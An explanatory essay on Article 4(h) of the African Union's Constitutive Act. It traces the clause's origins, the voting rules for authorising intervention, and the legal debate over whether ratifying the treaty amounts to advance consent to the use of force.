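# Article 4(h) of the African Union's Constitutive Act: Consenting in Advance to Intervention

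## What Article 4(h) says and the rules on force around it

Article 4(h) of the founding treaty of the African Union (AU), an organisation of 55 African states, gives the Union a right to intervene in a member state in response to war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity. The article's wording does not require the consent of the government in power there. Many lawyers therefore read a state's ratification of the treaty as advance consent to the use of force on its territory. Others doubt that a state can give such consent. The treaty took effect in 2001, and the Union has never exercised the right.

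The Organization of African Unity (OAU), through which the continent's governments had worked together since 1963, replaced its charter with a new treaty, the *Constitutive Act* (2001). Heads of state adopted the text in Lomé, Togo, on 11 July 2000, and it came into force on 26 May 2001. A state that signed was not bound until it also ratified the treaty, which means accepting it formally through its own constitutional procedure. Algeria, for instance, signed a day after the adoption and ratified the following May, according to the African Union (2000) table of signatures. All 55 members have since ratified, and lawyers who argue about consent to Article 4(h) are referring to this ratification.

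### The clause and its neighbours

Article 4 lists sixteen principles for the Union's work. The one under the letter (h) is "the right of the Union to intervene in a Member State". The Union may use the right "pursuant to a decision of the Assembly", and only "in respect of grave circumstances, namely: war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity". (On the website of its human rights commission the African Union numbers the principles instead of lettering them, so Article 4(h) appears there as item 8.)

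The Assembly consists of the heads of state and government of all the members. Under Article 7 it decides by consensus or, failing that, by two-thirds of the member states, which today means 37 of 55. Because that wording counts all members, not only those present, a government that stays away from the summit helps to defeat the proposal. Article 7 also lets the state where the intervention would take place vote. The Assembly may be slow to act, because it has to meet only once a year and an extraordinary session needs the approval of two-thirds of the members. This means 37 governments may have to agree before the Assembly can consider the question.

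The 15-member Peace and Security Council (PSC), which member states created by a 2002 protocol, can recommend an intervention to the Assembly but cannot order one. *Intervention and Consent* (Lieblich, 2014) points out that a state that is party to a conflict cannot vote when the PSC deals with that conflict, a safeguard missing from the Act's voting rule for the Assembly. The protocol repeats the right of intervention in its own Article 4(j), which is easily confused with Article 4(j) of the Constitutive Act, a provision on a different subject.

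The Act does not define "intervene". Amvane (2015), in *Intervention pursuant to article 4(h) of the Constitutive Act*, takes it to mean military intervention authorised by the Assembly and carried out by African forces, which is how most of the legal debate treats it. The Act sets no standard of evidence for the crimes, no limit on the size or length of an operation, and no rule for what happens if the target state fights back. It also does not specify whether the United Nations has to approve. Disputes over the meaning of the Act go to a Court of Justice and, until that court exists, to the Assembly, so the body that decides on an intervention would also decide whether Article 4(h) permits it. Article 4(h) gives the Union a right to intervene, but no victim or neighbouring state can use it to compel the Union to act.

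Article 4(h) gives the right to intervene to the Union, acting through the Assembly, and not to individual states. Member states are still bound by Article 4(g), which requires "non-interference by any Member State in the internal affairs of another", and Article 4(f), which bans the use of force between members. A single state therefore may not send troops into its neighbour, whatever is happening there. Kenya, for example, could not cite Article 4(h) to send its army into Somalia on its own decision.

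Article 4(j) is "the right of Member States to request intervention from the Union", and its stated purpose is to restore peace and security. The state that wants help makes the request, and no atrocity need have occurred. Amvane gives the Comoros as an example. In 2007 its president asked for the AU's support in a crisis over the island of Anjouan, and the PSC sent an electoral and security mission. When that did not end the crisis, he asked for more help. The Assembly, citing Article 4(j), called on capable members to help the government restore its authority on Anjouan, and African troops did so in 2008 in Operation Democracy. The Assembly did not ask the United Nations for authorisation, and according to Amvane it did not need to, because the government had invited the force.

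### The three crimes

The Act names the grave circumstances without defining them. Lawyers generally take the definitions from the 1948 Genocide Convention and the 1998 Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court.

- **War crimes** are serious violations of the laws of armed conflict, such as killing prisoners or deliberately attacking civilians.
- **Genocide** is killing, or certain other acts such as preventing births, with the intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group in whole or in part.
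- **Crimes against humanity** are acts such as murder, torture, deportation and rape that form part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians.

Of the three crimes, only war crimes require an armed conflict, so a government that massacres peaceful protesters could fall under Article 4(h) without any war. Genocide requires intent, which outsiders find hard to prove while the killing is still going on. Rebels can commit all three crimes, and Article 4(h) is not limited to crimes by the state. The wording also sets no minimum scale. Taken literally, it would cover the murder of one prisoner of war, which is a war crime, though the phrase "grave circumstances" suggests that the drafters had something much larger in mind.

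### The Charter rules on force

Nearly all AU members also belong to the United Nations, whose 1945 Charter contains the basic law on war. Article 2(4) forbids members to use or threaten force against any state's "territorial integrity or political independence". Lawyers accept this ban as a peremptory norm, a rule that states cannot contract out of, so two governments could not validly agree by treaty to invade a third.

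The Charter has two exceptions. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence, alone or with allies, "if an armed attack occurs" against a member. The UN Security Council may also authorise action by air, sea or land forces under Article 42 after finding under Article 39 that a threat to the peace exists.

Neither exception easily covers intervention against a government that slaughters its own people. Unless the violence crosses the border, its neighbours have no attack to defend themselves against. The Security Council can treat the slaughter as a threat to the peace, but a decision needs nine of its fifteen votes. Any of the five permanent members can also block it, and none of them is African (they are China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States).

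Under Article 53(1), "no enforcement action shall be taken" by regional agencies "without the authorization of the Security Council". The scope of this rule depends on the meaning of "enforcement action", and Amvane traces how that meaning narrowed. The negotiators of 1945 had in mind every measure open to the Security Council, including economic sanctions. When the Organization of American States, the regional body of the Americas, imposed collective economic measures on the Dominican Republic in 1960, the Soviet Union argued that these needed the Security Council's approval. That argument failed, and practice since then has confined the rule to military action. In 1997 the West African bloc ECOWAS put an embargo on Sierra Leone and then asked the Security Council to make it universal, without seeking permission for its own embargo.

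Peacekeeping also falls outside the rule, as long as the host state agrees to it. The AU can therefore suspend a member, impose sanctions or send peacekeepers to a willing host on its own authority. Amvane, however, classes intervention under Article 4(h), in which soldiers enter against the government's will, as enforcement action. He adds that under Article 103 of the Charter, a state's obligations to the United Nations prevail over those under any other treaty. He concludes that the AU must, in principle, ask the Security Council first, but allows for exceptions when the Council fails to decide.

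He classifies Article 4(h) intervention that way because the target state has not asked for the troops. A lawyer who counts ratification of the Constitutive Act as a form of agreement could instead group it with peacekeeping. Much of the argument about the clause is about what a state's consent can do and how long it lasts.

### Consent at the time and consent in advance

States often let foreign soldiers in for exercises, bases, or help against an insurgency. This does not breach Article 2(4), because a force that the government has invited is not used against the state. Lieblich adds that, under the general rule of state responsibility, valid consent removes the wrongfulness of an act towards the state that gave it, so long as the act stays within the limits of the consent. For example, a state that allows foreign airliners to cross its airspace has not agreed to bombers. Consent is valid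 only if someone with authority over the state's affairs gives it freely, so an agreement signed at gunpoint is invalid.

The Democratic Republic of Congo is the standard example of how such consent ends. Laurent Kabila took power there in 1997 with armed support from Rwanda and Uganda, and he agreed to the presence of their troops. At the end of July 1998 he announced that the presence of all foreign forces was over. Ugandan troops stayed, and Uganda later argued before the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, that Kabila's statement had named only the Rwandans. The judges rejected this, holding that a state needs no particular formalities to withdraw its consent and that Congo had done so by 8 August 1998 at the latest. Under the UN's definition of aggression, a state that keeps its troops in another country after consent has ended is committing aggression.

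Kabila gave ad hoc consent, which Lieblich calls "real-time" consent, in which the government of the day agrees to one particular operation. That government knows whose soldiers are coming and roughly why, and it can send them home. Advance consent, which Lieblich calls "forward-looking", is a state's agreement by treaty, before any crisis, to a later act against its own territory that would otherwise be unlawful. The government that gives it cannot know which troops will come, when they will come, or whether it will still be in office. Under Article 4(h), it also hands the decision to intervene to the Assembly, which judges whether the grave circumstances exist and in which the target state has one vote in 55.

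Suppose a country's government ratifies the Constitutive Act in 2001. Twenty years later a different, properly elected government of that country sends the army into a rebellious province, where soldiers kill thousands of civilians. The Assembly votes 40 to 15 to intervene. The country's president announces that he will treat any foreign soldier who crosses the border as an invader.

Suppose the leader of a member state has refused African Union troops and a veto has stopped the Security Council from acting. If he had asked for the troops, Article 4(j) would cover the operation and there would be little legal dispute. Self-defence is unavailable because his army has attacked no other country. The remaining legal basis is his state's ratification of the Constitutive Act in 2001.

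Those who want to intervene will argue that the state is the party to the treaty, so electing a new government does not cancel it. The president's lawyers will cite the Congo judgment and argue that consent to foreign troops lasts only as long as the government wants them there. The president could also take his country out of the Union, but under Article 31 of the Act a departing state must wait a year, during which its obligations continue. Lawyers have long disputed whether ratification is valid consent to force in such a case.

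A government that is committing the crimes covered by Article 4(h) is likely to object to intervention and unlikely to request it. If advance consent fails whenever the current government objects, Article 4(h) therefore adds little to Article 4(j), under which member states can request intervention.

### Invoking the right and exercising it

Some writers call Burundi in 2015 the first invocation of Article 4(h). This seems to contradict *Intervention in Response to Atrocities* (2022), an essay on the legal blog Afronomicslaw, which says that Article 4(h) "has yet to be acted upon".

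Invoking Article 4(h) and exercising it are different steps. The Peace and Security Council (PSC) invoked the article when it cited it as the ground for a proposed force in Burundi. Only the Assembly can exercise it, by authorising an intervention, and it has never done so. The PSC can recommend intervention, but its recommendation does not give troops the right to enter a country.

By the same test, several deployments do not count as uses of Article 4(h). The Assembly backed the Comoros operation, which sent African troops in combat gear into a member state, but the operation was based on the president's request under Article 4(j). AU peacekeeping missions, including some that have fought hard and stayed for years, do not count either, because they are based on the agreement of their host states.

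## From non-interference to a right to intervene, 1963–2005

For almost forty years before Article 4(h), African governments had promised not to interfere in one another's affairs. In May 1963 the 32 states that founded the OAU put "non-interference in the internal affairs of States" among the principles of its Charter. Most of them had been independent for less than five years, within borders that colonial powers had drawn, and they had reason to fear their neighbours. Togolese soldiers had killed their country's president, Sylvanus Olympio, that January, and many governments suspected foreign involvement. The Charter article that lists non-interference also condemns political assassination and subversion by other states.

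The founders also kept the organisation weak. Kioko (2025), in *The founding of the African Union and the search for African unity*, describes the OAU as essentially an alliance of independent states, with no court and no power to enforce its decisions. Ben Kioko was the African Union's Legal Counsel from 2001 to 2012 and led the small team that redrafted the Constitutive Act, so he writes as an insider, though 25 years later.

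### What discredited the old rule

Idi Amin's regime in Uganda killed perhaps 300,000 people between 1971 and 1979, and Amin chaired the OAU for a year during that time. In 1979 Tanzania's army, responding to a Ugandan attack, took Kampala and overthrew him. At the OAU summit that July, the leaders of Sudan and Nigeria criticised Tanzania. In 1986 Uganda's new president, Yoweri Museveni, told an OAU summit that Ugandan governments had killed some 750,000 of their own people over two decades while most of Africa kept silent. He rejected the argument that the Charter had required this silence. *The right of intervention under the African Union's Constitutive Act* (Kioko, 2003) draws on his speech to explain why the rule changed.

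Governments had earlier chances to change the OAU's rule of non-interference. The 1979 summit set up a committee of 14 states to review the Charter. By May 1982 the committee had proposed stronger language on human rights and considered an African defence force. Nobody acted on its report, for reasons that Kioko calls unclear. In 1993 the OAU created a mechanism for preventing and managing conflicts, but its founding declaration reaffirmed non-interference and made the mechanism depend on the parties' consent.

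The genocide in Rwanda began the following April. In about a hundred days, soldiers, militias and civilians, directed by an interim government, killed at least half a million people, most of them Tutsi. The OAU had helped to broker the 1993 peace agreement that was supposed to end Rwanda's civil war. In June 1994, while the killing continued, it seated a delegation from the interim government at its summit in Tunis.

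In 1998 the OAU appointed a panel of seven, led by Ketumile Masire, a former president of Botswana, to investigate the Rwandan genocide. Its report, *Rwanda: The Preventable Genocide*, blamed the United Nations, Western powers, Rwanda's neighbours and successive Rwandan governments. It also called the silence of the OAU and most African heads of state a "shocking moral failure".

Non-interference alone does not explain the failure to stop the 1994 genocide in Rwanda. UN peacekeepers were in the country with the government's agreement and a Security Council mandate. On 21 April, two weeks into the killing, the Council voted to cut the force from about 2,500 to 270. No legal rule prevented its members from reinforcing it instead. Article 4(h) has some value because it removes a legal excuse for inaction, but in 1994 most of the governments that could have sent troops did not want to.

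### West African troops in Liberia and Sierra Leone

In 1990 the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) sent troops into Liberia's civil war, while the OAU kept to mediation. Charles Taylor's rebels had entered the country in December 1989, and by the following summer President Samuel Doe held little more than part of the capital, Monrovia. In July he wrote to ECOWAS asking for a peacekeeping force. A committee of its members agreed in early August, and on 24 August several thousand troops, many of them Nigerian, landed at Monrovia's port. Burkina Faso's president, Blaise Compaoré, objected that ECOWAS had no business in a member's internal conflict. Taylor's men fought the force, and in September a different rebel faction seized Doe at the force's headquarters and killed him.

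ECOWAS had not asked the Security Council for permission. The Council first commented in January 1991, five months after the landing, in a presidential statement commending the bloc's efforts. In resolution 788 of November 1992, it commended them again and imposed an arms embargo on Liberia. The Council did not state in either text that it had authorised the landing. Salim Ahmed Salim, the OAU's Secretary-General, defended the operation at the time, arguing that no clause of the OAU Charter gave a government the right to kill its citizens or let them be killed.

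In May 1997 soldiers in Sierra Leone overthrew the elected president, Ahmad Tejan Kabbah, who fled to Guinea and asked for help. This time the OAU took a side. Its summit in Harare, a week after the coup, appealed to ECOWAS to help restore constitutional order. That October the Security Council followed ECOWAS in imposing an embargo and authorised the bloc to enforce it, but not to attack the junta. In February 1998 the West African force, again led by Nigeria, drove the junta out of Freetown. Within weeks the Council welcomed the end of the junta's rule and commended ECOWAS.

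These two cases are the main evidence for the view that the Security Council can approve regional force after the fact. Supporters of this view say that Article 53 of the Charter requires "the authorization of the Security Council" without specifying when it must come. The obvious reply is that praising a result is not the same as permitting the use of force. The praise was also easy to give, because no permanent member had a stake in Doe's enemies or in the Freetown junta. A regional force that enters first and hopes for approval later might find that a permanent member does have such a stake.

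Both presidents had also asked for the troops. Doe's authority to do so was doubtful because he had lost control of most of his country. Kabbah, though in exile, had a good claim to speak for his state. Neither operation is a precedent for the harder case of intervening in a state whose government controls its territory, commits atrocities and refuses outside help.

### Drafting the Act, 1999–2000

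The Libyan leader, Muammar Gaddafi, started the process that produced Article 4(h), though that was not his aim. At the OAU's 1999 summit in Algiers he proposed an extraordinary meeting on how to make the organisation more effective, and the other leaders agreed to hold it in his home town of Sirte that September. Ministers and ambassadors prepared papers for the meeting, but a few minutes before it opened, Gaddafi presented two proposals that neither the delegates nor the secretariat had seen. He offered a choice between a United States of Africa, on the American model, and a Union of African States, which Kioko compares to the Soviet Union.

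Most leaders thought Africa was not ready for a federation or a confederation. South Africa's president, Thabo Mbeki, said they were divided between those who wanted to run and those who wanted to walk. In the Sirte Declaration of 9 September 1999, the leaders settled on an "African Union" and told ministers to have a founding treaty ready by the following summer.

Salim hired outside consultants, who spent a month in Addis Ababa writing a draft. It kept the OAU alive and put it at the top of a pyramid, with the new Union and the planned African Economic Community underneath. Kioko attributes this to a misreading of the Sirte Declaration, and says that he and a few colleagues in the secretariat quickly rewrote the text. The rest went as follows:

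- **April and May 2000:** government experts and parliamentarians discussed the new draft in Addis Ababa and then in Tripoli.
- **31 May to 2 June:** ministers reviewed it in Tripoli and handed it to a working group of member states and the secretariat.
- **6 to 8 July:** the OAU's Council of Ministers, meeting in Lomé, went through it again and approved it.
- **10 to 12 July:** the heads of state met in Lomé and adopted it. (Kioko gives the date of adoption as 12 July; the treaty itself bears the date of 11 July.)

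In this account, Kioko does not name a government that proposed Article 4(h). The Libyan proposals he describes concerned political union and, later, a common army; none dealt with atrocities. He gives five reasons why the OAU gave way to the Union. One is the Rwandan genocide, but the other four have little to do with mass killing: the stalled review of the Charter, Africa's failure to speak with one voice abroad, slow economic integration, and the end of the Cold War. Masire's panel presented its report at the Lomé summit that adopted the Act, after ministers had approved the text. The report can therefore have had little influence on the wording of Article 4(h), though the genocide plainly weighed on the drafters.

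Kioko's 2003 article is the best evidence on whether the participants understood that they were permitting force without the Security Council. Kioko writes that when someone asked whether the Union could have a right to intervene other than through the Security Council, the question was "dismissed out of hand". He attributes this to frustration with the slow pace of reform at the United Nations and with its habit of attending to other parts of the world first. If he is right, the governments knew about the problem with Article 53 and went ahead anyway. His recollection does not show that they had thought through what it would mean for an African army to enter their own country against their orders.

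*Reflecting on 25 years of the African Union Constitutive Act* (Gueldich 2025), written while Hajer Gueldich was the Union's Legal Counsel, holds that Article 4(h) empowers the Union to intervene "without invitation". Tiyanjana Maluwa, who was legal counsel to the OAU when the Act was drafted, has praised the clause as an African contribution to international law. Afronomicslaw contrasts his praise with the doubts of two other international lawyers, Olivier Corten and Vaios Koutroulis, who suggest that the clause does not quite mean what many of its supporters say. Both Gueldich and Maluwa served the organisation whose treaty they were describing, so one would expect them to read its powers generously.

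The Act came into force on 26 May 2001, less than eleven months after its adoption and thirty days after two-thirds of the OAU's 53 members, or 36 states, had deposited their ratifications, as it required. The treaty for the African Economic Community, which many of the same governments had adopted in June 1991, had taken almost three years to come into force.

Supporters of advance consent can cite this speed as evidence of broad and willing agreement, but it could also mean that governments were joining a new continental organisation and gave little thought to one line in a list of sixteen principles. Governments that stayed out would have left the only body to which all their neighbours belonged, and they could not easily join the Union while declining Article 4(h).

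### The 2003 amendment

As the Assembly held its inaugural session in Durban in July 2002, Gaddafi submitted amendments to the Constitutive Act, the treaty that had just created the Union. He wanted a single African army, which the summit refused, and a rule against alliances incompatible with the Union's aims. Libya argued in a memorandum, quoted in Kioko's 2003 article, that once Africa had its own defence framework there would be "no need for agreements with non-African States". Gaddafi also wanted to delete Article 31, on withdrawal, because he thought it invited states to leave.

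Amara Essy, the interim head of the AU Commission, led a delegation to Libya to persuade Muammar Gaddafi that it was too early to amend the Act. The delegates told him that removing the article on withdrawal could not keep a state in the Union, and cited Indonesia, which withdrew from the United Nations in the 1960s although the Charter has no provision for leaving. They failed to convince him and eventually helped redraft his proposals in proper form. The Assembly adopted a protocol of amendments at an extraordinary session in Addis Ababa on 3 February 2003 and again in Maputo on 11 July.

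The African Union's *Protocole sur les amendements a l'Acte constitutif de l'Union africaine*, the French text of these amendments, deletes Article 31 and bars members from letting their territory serve as a base for subversion against one another. It also extends Article 4(h) beyond the three crimes to include, in the English version, "a serious threat to legitimate order", to restore peace and stability in the member state on the recommendation of the PSC.

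There is a reasonable case for adding threats to "legitimate order" to the clause. A coup triggered the 1997 intervention in Sierra Leone, which would have fitted the amended clause much better than the original. A coup is also easier to recognise than genocide, because there is no need to prove intent. But international law defines war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity, and it has no agreed definition of "legitimate order". A president who has rigged an election can call protests against him a threat to it. The analysts Kathryn Sturman and Evarist Baimu subtitled their 2003 article on the change "A shift from human security to regime security". Svicevic, a legal scholar, notes that observers saw the protocol as significantly expanding the Union's power to intervene militarily, though it has never come into force.

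The protocol needs ratification by two-thirds of the member states, which meant 36 until Morocco's return in 2017 brought the membership to 55 and the requirement to 37. By February 2009 the African Union had counted 45 signatures and 23 ratifications. Burundi, later the target of the only proposed intervention under Article 4(h), had ratified in December 2006. Kioko puts the total at 30 ratifications as of December 2025, seven short of what is needed. The African Union's *OAU/AU Treaties, Conventions, Protocols & Charters*, a table with entries updated as late as June 2026, still gives no date of entry into force. The grave circumstances in Article 4(h) remain the original three, although some writers quote the longer version as if it were the law.

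If seven more states ratified the protocol, it would come into force with 37 ratifications, but up to 18 members would not have accepted the new ground for intervention. Under the general law of treaties, an amendment does not bind an existing party that has not agreed to it, unless the treaty provides otherwise. The Act provides that amendments take effect once two-thirds of members have ratified them, but does not specify whether they then bind the rest. Lawyers for a state that had not ratified would argue that its consent in 2001 did not cover the new ground.

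### From report to decision

The Act specifies who decides on an intervention but not how the question reaches them. The African Union's *Protocol Relating to the Establishment of the Peace and Security Council* sets out those steps. Members adopted it in Durban on 9 July 2002, and it came into force on 26 December 2003, after 27 members, a simple majority, had ratified it.

The process would normally begin with information from the chairperson of the AU Commission, who runs an early-warning system and can bring to the PSC any matter that he or she thinks may threaten peace and security. The PSC's members usually meet as ambassadors, at least twice a month, so they can consider a report quickly.

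If the state concerned is one of the PSC's fifteen members, Article 8(9) provides for the others to invite it to present its case, after which it must withdraw. It takes no part in the discussion or the decision. The other fourteen seek consensus and, if they cannot reach it, decide by two-thirds of those voting. That means ten votes if all fourteen vote, or seven if only the quorum of ten does.

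Article 7(1)(e) of the Protocol establishing the Peace and Security Council (PSC) allows the PSC to recommend intervention to the Assembly in cases of war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity "as defined in relevant international conventions", a reference to outside definitions that the Constitutive Act lacks. Member states also agree in Article 7(3) to accept and carry out the PSC's decisions, but this adds little to the consent they gave by ratifying the Act, because the PSC can only make recommendations on Article 4(h) interventions.

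The Assembly then decides. If it cannot reach consensus, the ten governments that might pass a recommendation in the PSC would need 27 more to reach the required 37. Nineteen states are enough to block a proposal, and because the quorum is also 37, they could prevent the Assembly from meeting by staying away. The 16 members of the Southern African Development Community could defeat a proposal with three allies. The target state keeps its vote in the Assembly and would need 18 others to block intervention.

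Suspended members complicate this sum. Under Article 30 of the Act, a government that took power unconstitutionally may not take part in the Union's activities, and the Union has suspended many states after coups. A suspended state is still a member. Article 7 of the Act requires two-thirds of "the Member States of the Union", which on its plain meaning includes those that cannot vote. Rule 18 of the Assembly's own rules of procedure, on the other hand, counts two-thirds of the member states "eligible to vote". With nobody suspended the two give the same answer, and they move apart as suspensions mount up:

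| Members suspended | Votes needed if all 55 count | Governments needed to block | Votes needed if only eligible members count | Governments needed to block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37 | 19 | 37 | 19 |
| 3 | 37 | 16 | 35 | 18 |
| 6 | 37 | 13 | 33 | 17 |

The treaty should prevail over rules of procedure made under it, which favours the stricter count. Under that count, a suspended government cannot vote but its seat still counts in the total, so each coup that leads to suspension makes intervention anywhere on the continent harder to authorise. The rules also affect the target state, since a junta accused of atrocities loses its vote while an elected government accused of the same crimes keeps it.

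No state has a veto or a permanent seat, an equality that Gueldich regards as distinctive of the Union. She concedes that it puts pressure on consensus and often leads to long negotiations and diluted decisions. An Article 4(h) proposal would be especially prone to these problems, since the leaders prefer consensus to a vote and the accused president is present.

In *Reflections on the African Union's Right to Intervene*, Dyani-Mhango argues that the Union has a legal duty to intervene when the crimes occur, because its member states wrote the power into their founding treaty and then built organs to use it. The wording makes that hard to accept. The Act grants a "right", the PSC may "recommend" intervention under its Protocol, and neither text provides for what happens if the Assembly votes no or never meets. The preamble and principles express a strong commitment, and one could fairly blame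 the Union for ignoring it, but a duty that no court can enforce and that 19 governments can lawfully vote down is weak.

### The Standby Force as designed

Article 13 of the PSC Protocol provides for an African Standby Force, made up of military and civilian contingents that stay in their home countries until the Union calls on them. Its tasks include intervention in grave circumstances under Article 4(h). African defence chiefs worked out the details in a policy framework in May 2003, and the heads of state approved it the following year.

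The framework divides the force into five regional brigades, for the north, south, east, west and centre of the continent, which planners later sized at around 5,000 people each. The Union missed its 2010 deadline for having the brigades ready. The planners set deployment times for six kinds of mission, from military advisers attached to a political mission to intervention. Observers and simple peacekeeping forces were to deploy within 30 days, and complex peacekeeping operations within 90, with their soldiers arriving in the first 30. For an intervention in a case such as genocide, where the rest of the world was not acting promptly, a robust military force was to deploy within 14 days.

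Fourteen days is a demanding target. If the period had started on 7 April 1994, the first full day of the killing in Rwanda, troops would have been due on 21 April, the day the Security Council voted to withdraw most of the peacekeepers. By then a great many people were dead, but most of the genocide was still to come.

The soldiers' deadline, however, is counted from the Union's mandate, so it excludes the time needed to reach one. First the PSC has to meet and recommend intervention, the members may have to approve an extraordinary session, and the heads of state have to travel and decide. Nobody set a deadline for the Assembly's decision.

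### The Ezulwini Consensus

Article 17 of the PSC Protocol commits the PSC to work closely with the UN Security Council, which it recognises as having "primary responsibility" for international peace and security. The article does not require the Union to get the Security Council's permission before intervening.

African governments came closer to a position in early 2005, during debates on UN reform. In December 2004, a panel appointed by the UN Secretary-General had recommended that regional organisations always seek the Security Council's authorisation for peace operations, while recognising that in urgent cases they might seek it after an operation had begun. A committee of African ministers drafted a reply at Ezulwini, in Swaziland (now Eswatini), and the AU's Executive Council of foreign ministers adopted it in March. This reply, the Ezulwini Consensus, is best known for demanding two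 permanent African seats on the Security Council, with the veto, but it also has a passage on regional intervention.

In that passage the ministers argue that the Security Council is often far from a conflict and may misjudge it, so organisations closer by need the power to act. They agree with the panel that regional interventions should have the Council's approval, but add that in urgent situations the Council could grant it "after the fact", and that the United Nations should then pay for the intervention. The ministers thus made a stated policy of what had already happened in Liberia and Sierra Leone.

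In a neighbouring passage on the use of force, the ministers name two lawful grounds, self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter and intervention under Article 4(h), and call for a ban on any other use of force. This puts a clause in a regional treaty on a level with the Charter, which is hard to reconcile with their passage on Security Council approval. If Article 4(h) is a lawful ground in its own right, an intervention should not need the Council's approval, before or after the fact. If it does need approval, the members' ratification of the Act was not enough to make the force lawful.

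The ministers may have wanted to keep both options open, but UN members did not take up their formula on timing. At the World Summit that September, heads of state from every region accepted a responsibility to protect populations from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. They agreed to take collective action "through the Security Council", in cooperation with regional organisations where appropriate, and did not mention approval after the fact. African leaders joined in that agreement but did not amend Article 4(h) to match it.

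## Does ratifying the Act count as consent to force?

In the Ezulwini Consensus of 2005, African ministers named Article 4(h) as a lawful ground for force but did not explain how a clause in a regional treaty could have that effect. Lawyers who defend the claim usually begin with the ratifications. Their argument goes like this:

1. Force on a state's territory does not wrong that state if it has validly consented.
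2. A state can give its consent in advance, and can give it in a treaty.
3. A state that ratifies the Constitutive Act gives consent of this kind, for the three crimes and for operations that the Assembly authorises.
4. The Assembly can therefore send troops into a member state without asking the government of the day and without the Security Council's approval.

The last step claims both that a president cannot turn back a force his predecessors agreed to and that the force does not need the Security Council's permission. These claims need separate defences, because someone could accept the first and reject the second.

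By 2002, a year after the Act took effect, Ademola Abass and Mashood Baderin were making a version of the argument that ratification is consent to later intervention. Svicevic (2020), in *Re-assessing the (Continued) Need for UN Security Council Authorisation*, lists them, with a caveat, among several writers who treat ratification this way. Martin Kunschak, also on the list, calls the clause an "a priori invitation to intervene". Dan Kuwali, a lawyer in Malawi's armed forces, prefers "enforcement by consent". In *The end of humanitarian intervention*, he also treats the clause as a form of the responsibility to protect.

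In an April 2018 post on Opinio Juris, *Why Art. 4(h) of the AU's Constitutive Act Does Not Support UHI*, Kevin Jon Heller argued that ratifying the Act counts as consent to force. UHI is unilateral humanitarian intervention, in which states use force to stop atrocities without an invitation or a Security Council mandate. The United States, Britain and France had just bombed Syria, and some lawyers were citing Article 4(h) as evidence that international custom permits such attacks. Heller replied that unilateral humanitarian intervention is defined by the target's lack of consent, whereas AU members empowered the Assembly to authorise force on their own territory when they ratified the Act. He concluded that an Article 4(h) operation would be consensual even if the target state objected to it, and so cannot be a precedent for bombing a state that never consented.

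Heller compares this with the UN Charter. Under Articles 24 and 25, members let the Security Council act on their behalf and agree to carry out its decisions. In his view, a state has therefore legally consented to an attack that the Council authorises. The comparison supports the argument for advance consent, because nobody thinks a government can cancel a Security Council operation by objecting to it. But almost all the states that ratified the Act had also ratified the Charter, including Article 53, which forbids regional enforcement action without the Council's authorisation. If ratification is consent to whatever a treaty contains, they consented to that prohibition as well. Heller's post does not discuss Article 53, and his point about custom does not require him to.

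### Consent and the peremptory ban on force

Few lawyers dispute that a government may invite foreign troops. *Use of Force* (2022), an interim report by an International Law Association committee, calls the general principle "uncontested". It cites the International Court of Justice's 1986 Nicaragua judgment, which described intervention as "allowable at the request of the government of a State". The Security Council likewise recalled every state's "inherent and lawful right" to request assistance in resolution 387 of 1976, which *Intervention by invitation* quotes.

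These texts all concern governments that want help, so they settle little about a government that does not. An earlier committee of the Association found the Court's remarks "deceptive in their brevity" because they leave open who may consent, within what limits, and what happens if consent is withdrawn.

The first objection to the argument is that the ban on force is a peremptory norm. Under Article 20 of the United Nations' *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), valid consent removes wrongfulness, but Article 26 takes that defence away when the act breaches a peremptory norm. The Draft Articles are not a treaty, but courts often treat them as a statement of the law. Abass sets out both rules in *Consent Precluding State Responsibility* (2008). Article 26 also limits the other five defences he lists: self-defence, countermeasures, distress,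 necessity and force majeure (events beyond a state's control).

Read literally, these rules mean that no consent can excuse a breach of the ban on force, whether a state gave it by treaty in 2001 or on the day troops land. Ratifying the Act could not then make an intervention lawful, but every invited operation would also be illegal, including the one that the president of the Comoros requested in 2008. Nobody accepts that result, so this objection must be wrong, and lawyers have offered two explanations of the error.

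One view is that consent is part of the definition of the prohibited act. Troops who come by agreement are not using force against the state, so there is no breach to which Article 26 could apply. Amvane argues that Article 2(4) protects a state's territorial integrity and political independence, and that the prohibition no longer applies when the state agrees. The International Law Commission (2001), the UN body that drafted the articles, allowed for this view in its commentary on Article 26. It accepted that a state's consent may be relevant in applying some peremptory norms, and gave the example of a foreign military presence for a lawful purpose. The first substantive question in the International Law Association's outline for its final report is still whether consent is part of the rule or a defence to breaking it.

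The other account is that only the ban on aggression, the gravest kind of unlawful force, is peremptory. Fogwell (2013), in her master's dissertation *The legality of the African Union's right to intervention*, points out that the UN's definition of aggression includes using troops in another state in breach of the agreement that admitted them. Troops who keep to the agreement, she reasons, commit no aggression and so break no peremptory norm. The Commission's 2022 list of such norms gives her some support because it includes the ban on aggression but not the ban on force as a whole, although the list is not presented as complete. However, in his Afronomicslaw essay, Dire Tladi, who led the Commission's work on that list and is now a judge of the International Court of Justice, describes the entire prohibition in Article 2(4) as peremptory.

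Fogwell's reply is also incomplete, because the same definition covers troops who stay on after consent has ended, as Uganda's did in Congo. Her reply therefore holds only while the target state's agreement lasts. Whether a hostile president can end that agreement is a separate dispute.

The peremptory character of the ban on force does not by itself defeat advance consent, but it makes a mistake about consent more serious. If an intervening state lacked valid consent, Article 26 of the Articles on State Responsibility would also prevent it from pleading necessity, that is, from arguing that it had no other way to stop the killing.

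### Consent given before the event

The Commission's commentary on Article 20 accepts that a state may consent to an act in advance or while it is taking place. Gregory Fox and Girmachew Aneme, whom Svicevic cites, conclude that consent to a future intervention is as valid as consent given at the time. States routinely give advance consent to milder acts, in treaties that let an ally keep bases or move troops across their territory.

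But a base agreement covers something the host government wants, at least at the time, whereas the target government will probably resist an operation under Article 4(h). According to Svicevic's summary, Eliav Lieblich regards that kind of forward-looking consent as unlawful on its face and would require ad hoc consent for each intervention.

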